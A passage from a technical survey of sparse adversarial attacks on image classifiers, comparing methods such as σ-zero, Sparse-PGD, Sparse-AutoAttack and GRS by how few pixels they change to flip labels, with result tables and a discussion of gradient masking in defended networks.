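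Modas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained against small dense changes. The median number of pixels the attack changed to flip an image nearly doubled, from 13 (1.27% of the image) to 25 (2.44%), which they describe as a slight change.

The altered images usually failed to fool other networks. When Modas and colleagues tested images made for one ImageNet network on another, the second network mislabelled only 8.2% to 28.2% of them, depending on the pair of networks. A minimum count therefore applies to one classifier and doesn't show that the same pixels matter to classifiers in general.

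### What the valid range costs

SparseFool clips every value as it goes because a simpler method, the L1 version of DeepFool, can push values outside the valid range. When the boundary is flat, the smallest change in the L1 norm that crosses it alters only the value with the largest weight. In the example above, this raises A from 0.9 to 1.275, which flips the label but makes A brighter than white.

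This method produced the 19-pixel flips on VGG-16 that mostly failed after clipping. Modas and colleagues also tried clipping inside the method's loop, but the results were no better. The method has no rule for what to do when the value it selects reaches the end of its allowed range. SparseFool's fourth step handles this case by locking the value.

On the same network, SparseFool's median was about 90 pixels, nearly five times as many. Keeping pixel values within the valid range probably doesn't account for all of this increase, because Sparse-RS also kept to that range and flipped 97.6% of its VGG-16 images with 50 pixels. Some of SparseFool's 90 must therefore come from its preference for small total change.

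Dense attacks can often ignore the valid range of pixel values because they change each value so little that few leave it. A sparse attack changes only a few values, so it changes them as much as it can, which can push them out of range. A low pixel count therefore means little unless an image file could store the altered image.

Carlini and Wagner keep each new value between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)$ and searching over $v$. They also round the results to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding undoes the flip, they restore it by adjusting one value at a time.

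### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for the count

The L0 norm gives gradient descent nothing to work with. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all and stays flat after that. The σ-zero attack, by Cinà and colleagues, replaces it with a smooth formula. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the $i$-th of $d$ input values, the approximate count is

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001.$$

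A large change contributes almost 1 and a very small one almost 0. For four values of the change, the table shows the contribution and its slope, which is how quickly the contribution falls as the change shrinks.

| Change in the value | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approximate count is 1.996, while the true count is 3. The slope is about a thousand times steeper for a change of 0.01 than for one of 0.5. Gradient descent on this formula therefore shrinks small changes towards zero and barely alters large ones, so an attack ends up with a few large changes.

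The attack minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the approximate count divided by $d$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The second is the margin plus 1 while the label is correct, and zero once it flips. For a frog picture with a margin of 2.1, the second term starts at 3.1. The attack mostly reduces the margin until the label flips, then starts removing changes to lower the count. If it removes too many and the correct label returns, so does the margin term. Because of this switching, the attack doesn't need the constant that Carlini and Wagner had to tune for each image.

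Gradient descent alone would leave thousands of values with tiny changes, and each would add 1 to the true count. The attack therefore also uses a threshold, $\tau$, and undoes any change smaller than it. The loop runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the sum and divide it by its largest entry, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move against the gradient, with a step size that starts at 1, and clip the values to the valid range.
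3. Undo every change smaller than $\tau$, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce the step size according to a fixed schedule.
5. If the label has flipped, raise $\tau$ by 0.01 times the step size, so that fewer changes survive the next round. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
6. If this is the sparsest flip so far, save it.

In the first round, the attack can keep changes only to values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest, and it can move the value with the largest gradient all the way to black or white. It therefore makes large changes from the start, but unlike JSMA, it can later undo any of them.

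Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. The table gives the median number of changed values, out of 3,072, for two CIFAR-10 networks. They label one as their standard network, but the medians for the full attack on both networks match those of networks trained to resist L1 attacks.

| Version of the attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
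| Threshold fixed at its starting value | 32 | 21 |
| Gradient not rescaled | 65 | 46 |
| Threshold fixed and gradient not rescaled | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold, gradient rescaled | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without the threshold, the smooth formula leaves almost every value changed. Adjusting the threshold made almost no difference to these medians as long as the attack rescaled the gradient, but it does make the attack easy to use, because the starting threshold hardly matters. In another test at the default $\sigma$, varying the starting threshold from 0 to 0.5 moved the median by at most one value.

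### The medians σ-zero found

The next table gives σ-zero's median counts after 100 and 1,000 rounds. These are feature counts, not pixel counts, and images that the model misclassified before any changes count as zero. Cinà and colleagues used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Network | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarially trained, DDN method | 22 | 16 |
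| MNIST | Adversarially trained, TRADES method | 13 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard WideResNet | 9 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine defended networks | 14 to 43 | 10 to 32 |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNet | Three defended networks | 4 to 32 | 3 to 23 |

The attack eventually flipped every image on all these networks. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the median of five changed values means that between two and five pixels changed. Misclassified images have little influence on this median, since the network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly.

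Counts of zero matter much more on ImageNet. The defended network with a median of 3 labels only 62.56% of images correctly, so over a third of its counts are probably zero, which could be why it seems easier to fool than the standard network. Cinà and colleagues tested two other defended ImageNet networks, and both had a median of 0, which can happen only if a network got at least half the images wrong before the attack.

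The defended networks were trained mainly against dense changes, but their defences also helped somewhat against sparse ones. On CIFAR-10, where most networks have similar accuracy, the defences raised the median count from 5 to between 10 and 32. The highest median, 32, came from a network trained against changes that are small in the L1 norm. An L1 limit allows an attacker to change a few values by a large amount, so the training images probably included some that resembled sparse attacks.

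Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 cut the medians by a fifth to a half, so the figures for 100 rounds were clearly too high. The figures for 1,000 rounds are probably closer to the lowest this attack can reach. When Cinà and colleagues ran it for 5,000 rounds on eight CIFAR-10 networks, the share of images that flipped within 24 features rose by at most 4.3 percentage points. A different attack could still find smaller sets.

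The attack is fast, taking 0.74 seconds per image on the standard CIFAR-10 network and 1.18 seconds on the standard ImageNet network with 1,000 rounds. SparseFool took about seven seconds per ImageNet image in its paper's tests, though on older hardware.

### Minimising whole pixels instead of single values

ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, uses a smooth count that can treat the three channels of a pixel as one unit. If an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by $r$, $g$ and $b$, that pixel contributes

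$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{r^2+g^2+b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

ATOS starts with $\sigma$ at about 1.73 and gradually reduces it, whereas σ-zero keeps it fixed. At the starting value, the formula behaves much like a sum of squares, so changing one channel of a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.04 to the total and changing all three by 0.5 adds 0.12. Once $\sigma$ has fallen to about 0.1, either change adds almost exactly 1. If an attack has already changed one channel, changing the other two then barely increases the total.

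The attack runs ten stages of 200 gradient steps each and halves $\sigma$ after each stage. By the last stage, $\sigma$ is about 0.003, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The attack then rounds the image to whole brightness levels, which removes tiny leftover changes. If the label hasn't flipped, the attack doubles the weight on misclassification and starts again from the original image.

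The paper compares this mode with one that minimises single values, using only images each network had classified correctly. ResNet-152 is a large version of ResNet, and ViT-S16 is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Minimising single values | Minimising whole pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 14 values in 10 pixels | 18 values in 6 pixels |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 141 values in 131 pixels | 256 values in 98 pixels |
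| ViT-S16, ImageNet | 371 values in 283 pixels | 605 values in 211 pixels |

The table gives both kinds of count, which helps in interpreting papers that give only one. When ATOS minimised the number of single values changed, the number of pixels changed was 71% to 93% of the number of values. Minimising whole pixels instead changed more values but 25% to 40% fewer pixels.

If the same ratios held for σ-zero on the standard CIFAR-10 network, the five values it changes would lie in about four pixels, and a version that minimised pixels instead of values would need about three. These estimates are rough because the networks and attacks differ, but they are close to the median of 2 pixels that CornerSearch found on Network in Network.

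The ImageNet counts are probably far from the true minimum. On the transformer, an older attack in the same comparison changed only 142 pixels. Sparse-RS flipped 94.6% of its images with 50 pixels on ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. Users must also choose several ATOS settings for each network, and a poor choice would raise the count.

Forcing the label that the network considered least likely took 16 pixels on the CIFAR-10 network, 396 on ResNet-152 and 501 on the transformer. These labels are the hardest targets, so they take more pixels than a randomly chosen wrong label would.

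When ATOS also penalised large changes in brightness, the largest change in each image was about 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on ImageNet. The counts rose to 48 pixels on the CIFAR-10 network, 739 on ResNet-152 and 459 on the transformer. The low counts in the table therefore depend on the attacker being free to change a pixel's colour drastically.

### A recent count for MNIST

Both of σ-zero's MNIST networks were adversarially trained, so its medians of 16 and 9 pixels don't measure how few pixels would flip a standard digit classifier. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) is mainly about mathematical optimisation, but one of its examples is a small test of an attack on an undefended digit classifier, a small convolutional network.

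A penalty method replaces a constraint, such as the requirement that the label flip, with a penalty for violating it, then raises the penalty until the solution satisfies the constraint. The paper compares two versions of this method with a simpler method that works directly on the L0 norm. On the first 100 MNIST training images, the better penalty version changed about 11 pixels on average, the simpler method about 17, and the other penalty version about 29.

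The two penalty methods differed only in the inner solver, but one changed nearly three times as many pixels as the other on the same images and network. The lowest of these averages, 11, is close to SparseFool's median of 13 on LeNet, but it comes from only 100 training images, and networks usually classify training images more confidently than new ones. CornerSearch, which doesn't compute gradients, had a lower median than either, 7 pixels, on 1,000 test images and another network.

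## How many images flip within a fixed pixel budget

Testing the classifier at several fixed pixel budgets shows how the number of pixels needed varies across images. A median of 7 pixels alone doesn't show whether the other half of the images need 8 pixels or 80.

Write $R(k)$ for the robust accuracy at a budget of $k$ pixels, so that $R(0)$ is the ordinary accuracy. With a perfect attack, $R(k)$ would be the share of images whose minimum count is above $k$. The median would be the budget at which this curve drops to 50%, and the mean would be the sum of the whole curve:

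$$\text{mean count}=R(0)+R(1)+R(2)+\cdots$$

An image that needs 3 pixels is part of $R(0)$, $R(1)$ and $R(2)$, so it adds 3 to the count. An image the network already got wrong adds nothing. The curve therefore gives both averages but can't be recovered from them. With a real attack, the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

In November 2026, Hon Ming Yan and Chun Pong Lau published such curves for several CIFAR-10 networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The table shows three of them, measured on 1,000 or 2,000 test images with sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of three attacks explained below. One defended network was trained against changes with a small L∞ norm (the largest change to any single value), and the other against changes with a small L2 norm.

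| Pixels allowed | Standard network | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 15 | – | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 | – | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | – | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The median is at most 3 pixels for the standard network, at most 5 for the L∞-trained one and between 6 and 10 for the L2-trained one. The L2-trained network is the most robust by median, but its lead over the L∞-trained network shrinks from 15 percentage points at a budget of 5 pixels to 2 at 15, and at 20 it is slightly behind. That reversal may not be real, because Yan and Lau's own attack puts the two networks in the opposite order at 20 pixels. If we count an image as flipped when either attack succeeds, the two networks are about tied at that budget, with 3.8% and 3.9% of images surviving.

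With a budget of 10 pixels, almost all images flip on the standard network, so this test couldn't show whether another standard network was slightly more or less robust.

### PGD0: take a step, then keep k pixels

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a common attack for dense changes. It takes a step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then moves to the nearest image that the rules allow. Croce and Hein adapted it to pixel budgets. Each round of their version, PGD0, works as follows:

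1. Take a large step along the gradient, which usually changes every pixel.
2. Clip the new values to the valid range.
3. For each pixel, work out how much closer the image stays to the result of step 1 if the pixel keeps its new colour instead of returning to the original. This gain is a difference between squared distances.
4. Keep the $k$ pixels with the largest gains and restore all the others.

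Here is an invented example with three greyscale pixels and a budget of two.

| Pixel | Original | After the step | After clipping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

PGD0 keeps A and C. The step moved B as far as A, but most of that move went past white.

Croce and Hein tested PGD0 on undefended networks, using 500 images per dataset. On MNIST, with a budget of 15 pixels, PGD0 failed to flip 3.6% of images, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10 pixels, CornerSearch did better, failing on 2.2% of images compared with 7.0% for PGD0. PGD0 was much faster in another of their CIFAR-10 tests, taking 0.19 seconds per image for one budget while CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds. But PGD0 needs a separate run for every budget.

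PGD0 tends to get stuck with the pixels it selects early. Changes to the selected pixels accumulate from round to round, while every other pixel returns to its original colour. A new pixel can therefore replace a selected one only if a single step changes it by more than the selected pixel's accumulated change.

### Sparse-PGD: separate the positions from the colours

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, avoid this problem by giving every pixel both a planned colour change and a score. The $k$ pixels with the highest scores form a mask, and the attack applies only their planned changes. Each round has four steps:

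1. Apply the planned changes inside the mask and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move the planned colour values by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, keeping them in the valid range.
3. Update the scores. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by the planned change in each channel and add up the results. The sum estimates how much the pixel's change adds to the loss, or would add if the pixel were in the mask.
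4. Rebuild the mask from the $k$ highest scores.

Suppose the gradient at a pixel is 2 for red, −1 for green and 0.5 for blue, and the planned change is +0.6, −0.2 and 0. The estimate is 1.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.4, so the pixel's score goes up. If the pixel still isn't selected for the mask, it keeps its higher score for the next round, whereas under PGD0 it would start again.

The scores can also drift for a long time without changing which $k$ are highest. If the mask stays the same for three rounds in a row, the attack replaces all the scores with random ones.

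Zhong and Liu use two versions of step 2. The projected version updates the planned colours only for pixels in the mask, so a pixel entering the mask for the first time still has its random starting colour. The unprojected version updates the planned colours of all pixels, although the gradient is computed on an image without most of those changes. They found that the projected version is better at refining a promising set of pixels and the unprojected version is better at exploring new sets.

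### Sparse-AutoAttack: three attempts at every image

Sparse-AutoAttack, also by Zhong and Liu, runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then the random search Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks flips it, and later attacks skip images that are already broken.

A combination of attacks can't do worse than its best member, and it often does better because the members fail on different images. On Yan and Lau's standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 5 pixels, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left 8.7% and 18.6% of images unbroken, Sparse-RS left 6.8%, and all three together left 5.7%. Sparse-PGD therefore broke about 22 of the 2,000 test images that Sparse-RS had missed.

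Zhong and Liu also tested the combination on the full CIFAR-10 test set, where changing at most 15 pixels per image cut a standard ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.9% to 0.0%. Accuracy also fell to 0.0% on 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, when the attack could change at most 200 pixels, or 0.4% of each image.

In the same study, the random search attack Sparse-RS was much weaker on photographs of traffic signs resized to 224 by 224 pixels. With a budget of 600 pixels, it failed to flip 18.0% of them, while each version of Sparse-PGD failed to flip 0.3%.

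### GRS: the gradient proposes and the loss decides

Yan and Lau describe Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS as the same kind of search, in which each step proposes a change to the current set of pixels and then accepts or rejects it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even those that make the attack worse. Sparse-RS proposes random changes and accepts only those that help. Yan and Lau's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts only those that help.

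They justify the strict rule with a bound on how wrong the gradient can be. If an attack changes a pixel's colour by $v$, the gradient $g$ predicts that the margin will change by $g\cdot v$. The error in this prediction is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\|v\|_2^2}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes as the pixel's colour changes. A typical dense attack changes each value by at most 8/255, while a sparse attack may change it by up to 1, or about 32 times as much. The predicted effect grows 32-fold, but the bound on the error grows about 1,000-fold. The gradient can therefore suggest which pixels to try, but only running the network shows whether a change works.

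GRS starts with $k$ random pixels in random colours and computes the margin and gradient. It then repeats these steps:

1. Score every pixel outside the set by the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for any new colour.
2. Score every pixel in the set by how much the gradient predicts the margin would rise if it went back to its original colour.
3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high scores from step 1, and the same number to remove, favouring low scores from step 2.
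4. Give each new pixel the colour that the gradient favours, with every channel at 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
6. Don't propose the same pixels again until the attack has accepted a swap.

As in Sparse-RS, the number of pixels per swap shrinks over time, eventually to one.

As an example of step 1, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) and the margin's gradient there is −2 for red, 0.5 for green and 1 for blue. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by another 0.25 and 0.5. The pixel's score is therefore 2.25, and its proposed colour is pure red. In a frog picture with a margin of 2.1, changing this one pixel should flip the label, based on the gradient. If the network's margin actually rises to 2.3, GRS undoes the change.

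The draws in step 3 follow the gradient more closely for removals than for additions. A pixel outside the set whose score is two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn for addition as an average one, while a pixel in the set whose score favors removal by the same margin is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn for removal. Yan and Lau made the draws differ because they found that the gradient was often a better guide to which pixels to remove than to which to add.

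The acceptance rule mattered most among the parts of GRS they tested. When they made GRS accept every swap, the share of unbroken images rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network at 5 pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on a standard ImageNet network at 50 pixels. In a slightly earlier version of GRS, using a random corner colour instead of the colour picked using the gradient left 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images unbroken on five CIFAR-10 tests, and choosing pixels at random left 0.5 to 1.3 points more.

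### Standard networks at 5 to 100 pixels

Yan and Lau tested the attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images (1,000 for the larger networks) and 1,000 ImageNet validation images, after choosing the GRS settings on other images. Every attack ran for 10,000 iterations or queries. They then reran the network on each successful image to confirm the flip, and checked how many pixels had changed and that all pixel values were within the valid range.

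The table shows the share of all test images that two standard networks still classified correctly after the attacks. The networks are a version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the last column, an image counts as flipped if either sparse-AutoAttack or GRS flipped it.

| Dataset | Pixels allowed | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Either attack |
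|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, changing 10 pixels was enough to flip all but about two of the 2,000 images. On the ImageNet network, changing 100 pixels was enough to flip all but three of the 1,000.

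Images that the network misclassified before the attack also count as broken. This raises the broken share more for ImageNet, where mistakes are more common. If the ResNet-50 labelled 76% of the images correctly before the attack, which is typical for that network, the 17.6% that survived at 20 pixels would be about 23% of the correctly labelled images.

GRS and sparse-AutoAttack are nearly equal on these networks. At 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, GRS flipped 14 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed and missed 20 that sparse-AutoAttack flipped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 100 pixels on ImageNet, sparse-AutoAttack flipped every image that GRS did and six more, so it probably has a small advantage there.

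GRS achieves this with less computation than sparse-AutoAttack. Yan and Lau count a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two. By this count, each iteration of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three units and each Sparse-RS query takes one, so sparse-AutoAttack can take up to seven units per iteration.

More searching would still lower the share of images that don't flip. On the CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 5 pixels, the earlier version of GRS failed to flip 5.8% of images after 10,000 steps and 5.2% after 23,000. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps left only 4.6% that neither run had flipped. Starting again from different random pixels seems to help more than continuing the same search.

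### Defended networks

Yan and Lau also tested eleven defended CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. Nine had been trained against dense changes. Zhong and Liu trained the other two, sAT and sTRADES, against Sparse-PGD with a budget of 120 pixels. sAT used ordinary adversarial training, while sTRADES used TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistent predictions under attack.

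The table again shows the share of images that survived.

| Network | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five L∞-trained networks | 9–10% | 6–16% | 5–9% | 3–9% |
| Four L2-trained networks | 6–15% | 11–18% | 5–14% | 6–12% |
| sAT | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Training a network against dense changes helps, but changing 20 pixels still flips most images on such a network. On the standard network, changing just 10 pixels flipped almost all of them. Zhong and Liu also tested two networks trained against changes that are small in the L1 norm, and on both, about 17% of the images did not flip.

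GRS had its clearest advantage on defended networks. Across Yan and Lau's 13 CIFAR-10 tests, which include the standard network at both budgets, GRS broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, while sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that GRS missed. Sparse-AutoAttack did significantly better on only one CIFAR-10 network, which was L2-trained.

On ImageNet, the defence helped less than one might expect from the table above. When sparse-AutoAttack could change up to 20 pixels, three L∞-trained convolutional networks still classified 11.4% to 19.1% of images correctly, close to the 17.6% for the standard ResNet-50. Defended ImageNet networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, which lowers their robust accuracy, so the defence may help more than these figures show.

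An L∞-trained vision transformer did much better, with 46.1% of images surviving at 20 pixels, 28.4% at 50 and 14.7% at 100. GRS reduced these shares slightly, to 44.6%, 26.4% and 14.5%. Yan and Lau did not test an undefended transformer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the network's design and how much from its training.

### Gradient masking

With a budget of 20 pixels, Sparse-PGD flipped only a quarter of the images on sAT. Random search, which doesn't use gradients, flipped more than half of the rest. This is gradient masking, where the gradient leads the attack away from the pixels that would flip the label.

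The masking is even clearer when the budget changes. The next table shows the share of images that survived on sAT.

| Pixels allowed | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Raising the budget from 5 pixels to 30 increased the share of images flipped by only 8 percentage points with Sparse-PGD, but by 54 points with random search. If robust accuracy stays high and nearly flat as the budget grows, the attack may therefore be unable to find the useful pixels, however many it is allowed to change.

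The training itself is a likely cause. A network trained on images that Sparse-PGD produces can learn to classify them by becoming harder to fool, or by developing gradients that steer Sparse-PGD towards harmless pixels. Both seem to have happened. Random search flipped far fewer images on sAT and sTRADES than on the other defended networks, so much of their robustness is probably real, but testing with Sparse-PGD greatly overstated it.

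Zhong and Liu give a more general explanation. After each gradient step, the attack must return to an image with only $k$ changed pixels, so the resulting move can differ greatly from the gradient step. This is true for every network, yet Sparse-PGD did better than random search on the L2-trained ones, so the gradients of sAT and sTRADES must be unusually misleading. Yan and Lau's measurements support this, since ranking the pixels to add by gradient was slightly worse than ordering them randomly on these two networks.

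Surprisingly, then, GRS broke more images than Sparse-RS on sTRADES, leaving 58.0% unbroken against 61.4%. Removing the gradient from the earlier version of GRS raised the unbroken share from 58.0% to 61.8%, so the gradient does help the search as a whole. Yan and Lau have no explanation for this and list it as an open question.

Masking can also make a defence that barely works look effective. Zhong and Liu trained two CIFAR-10 networks against PGD0. At 20 pixels, 56.0% and 61.1% of the images survived PGD0. Only 2.4% and 4.5% survived sparse-AutoAttack, fewer than on any network they tested that was trained against dense changes.

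Croce and Hein had already found an extreme case on MNIST. On an L∞-trained network with a budget of 15 pixels, SparseFool failed to flip 96.0% of 500 images and PGD0 failed to flip 60.0%. CornerSearch, which doesn't use gradients, flipped all of them. Testing with only the two gradient attacks would have put the network's robust accuracy at about 50% or more, when it was actually zero.

### From a budget to a minimum

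An image that flips within a 20-pixel budget might also flip with fewer changed pixels. Counting the changed pixels in the altered image rarely helps determine this, because GRS, like Sparse-RS, uses its whole budget.

Testing an attack at several pixel budgets gives a range for the fewest pixels it needs to flip each image. If the attack fails at 5 pixels and succeeds at 8, it needs between 6 and 8. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, about 5% of images fall in this range.

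To find the smallest successful budget for an image that flips at 20 pixels, a binary search would try 10 pixels, then 5 or 15 depending on the result, and finish in at most five more runs. But if the attack misses a flip at 10 pixels, the search moves to higher budgets and returns a count of at least 11, even if the true minimum is 4.

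## How far attacks disagree on the same model

The number of pixels an attack changes is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to flip the classifier, and running several attacks on the same network and images shows how loose that bound can be.

Croce and Hein ran this comparison in 2019 with one Network in Network classifier per dataset. The classifiers labelled 99.66% of MNIST digits and 90.62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The pixel counts below come from the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network already misclassified.

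| Attack | Needs | MNIST: flipped | Median | Mean | CIFAR-10: flipped | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | Scores | 97.38% | 7 | 9.21 | 99.56% | 2 | 2.75 |
| Pointwise | Label only | 92.35% | 8 | 8.82 | 100% | 3 | 4.63 |
| SparseFool | Gradients | 100% | 12 | 19.44 | 100% | 12 | 16.10 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Gradients | 87.9% | 44 | 46.04 | 100% | 11 | 16.55 |
| JSMA | Gradients | 99.6% | 46 | 83.92 | 100% | 47 | 54.5 |

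The highest median among the five attacks is more than 6 times the lowest on MNIST and more than 23 times the lowest on CIFAR-10. Both gradient-free attacks beat all three gradient-based ones.

The design of the attacks probably explains more of the gap than chance or computing time does. SparseFool minimises the total amount of change rather than the number of pixels changed, and JSMA changes pixels in pairs and never restores one. CornerSearch gave the same two medians in each of ten repeated runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap, at least for that attack. Computing time doesn't explain it either, because the Carlini-Wagner attack took about 300 seconds per MNIST image, 30 times as long as CornerSearch, and still changed six times as many pixels.

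The difference between the two networks also depends on the attack. CornerSearch's median number of changed pixels is 3.5 times as high on the MNIST network as on the CIFAR-10 network, and Carlini and Wagner's is 4 times as high. SparseFool's median is almost the same on both networks, and so is JSMA's.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch, SparseFool and PGD0 on the 89 of 100 Restricted ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. SparseFool changed a median of 101 pixels and CornerSearch 50, but CornerSearch took about 16 minutes per image and SparseFool 17 seconds. With a limit of 100 pixels, CornerSearch flipped 64.0% of the images, SparseFool 49.4% and PGD0 39.3%.

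Croce and Hein took that ResNet-50 from a study by Tsipras and colleagues of how robustness trades off against accuracy, and they don't specify whether it was adversarially trained. SparseFool's median of 101 suggests a standard model, because it is in the range of 90 to 146 that Modas and colleagues found on ordinary ImageNet networks. This evidence is weak, though, because merging the classes into nine also changes the count. The median of 50 is therefore best left out of comparisons that depend on the network being undefended.

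### Which defence looks best depends on the attack

Croce and Hein also attacked several small MNIST networks with a budget of 15 pixels. The table gives the share of 500 images that survived each attack. The L0-trained network learned from images that PGD0 had altered.

| Network | Pointwise | SparseFool | PGD0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| L∞-trained | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
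| L2-trained | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| L0-trained | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

The L∞-trained network is the weakest of the four, but it looks the most robust when tested only with SparseFool. The L0-trained network looks the most robust under PGD0, and the L2-trained network does under the other two attacks.

The lowest figure in each row is the best available upper bound on robust accuracy. These bounds are 3.6%, 0.0%, 34.0% and 39.8%. The L0-trained network is slightly ahead of the L2-trained one on this measure, but a better attack could change the order.

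On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10 pixels, the L0-trained network was the most robust under all four attacks, but the measured benefit of its training depended on the attack. Under SparseFool, 57.0% of images survived on the standard network and 63.8% on the L0-trained one. Under CornerSearch, the figures were 2.2% and 46.0%. A weak attack can understate the benefit of a defence because it often fails on the undefended network too.

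### Eight attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks

In the σ-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues ran a different set of attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows the median number of features each attack changed, out of 3,072 input values. It covers two networks, one standard and one trained against small L∞ changes.

| Attack | How it searches | Defended: median | Defended: flipped | Standard: median | Standard: flipped |
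|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | Smooth version of the count | 11 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| BB, given a starting image | Follows the decision boundary towards the original | 16 | 100% | 7 | 100% |
| VFGA | Adds random noise to selected values | 24 | 99.92% | 11 | 99.99% |
| FMN | Gradient steps with an adjustable budget | 26 | 100% | 7 | 100% |
| PDPGD | Looser substitutes for the count | 63 | 100% | 27 | 100% |
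| EAD | Penalises total change | 90 | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| SparseFool | Flat approximation of the boundary | 3,072 | 56.39% | 3,072 | 56.56% |
| BB, finding its own start | Follows the decision boundary towards the original | None | 14.70% | 7 | 100% |

On the defended network, the median number of values changed ranges from 11 to every value in the image, depending on the attack. One attack has no finite median because it flipped fewer than half the images.

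The two BB rows come from the same attack, by Brendel, Bethge and others, which needs a misclassified image to start from. On the standard network, it finds one by itself and does just as well as when it is given one. On the defended network, it usually fails to find one and stops. Its 14.70% includes the 10.31% of images that the network already misclassified before the attack, so it flipped only about 5% of the others, compared with all of them when it was given a starting image.

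With EAD, the median number of values changed to fool the network fell from 126 without the defence to 90 with it, which suggests that the defence made the network easier to fool. With σ-zero, FMN, VFGA and PDPGD, the median at least doubled, which suggests the opposite.

### SparseFool's conflicting results

SparseFool flipped every CIFAR-10 image in Croce and Hein's test, with a median of 12 pixels. Modas and colleagues, who invented the attack, also reported 100% success, with medians of 11 and 13 pixels on two other standard networks. But in the σ-zero tests, SparseFool flipped only 56.56% of images on a standard network, with a median of 3,072 values.

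Several possible explanations fail:

- **Units.** Twelve pixels contain at most 36 values, so switching from pixels to values can only triple the count.
- **Failed images.** Cinà and colleagues count a failure as infinity, which raises the median. But only 11.19% of all images flipped within 50 values, so even the median over the flipped images alone would be above 50.
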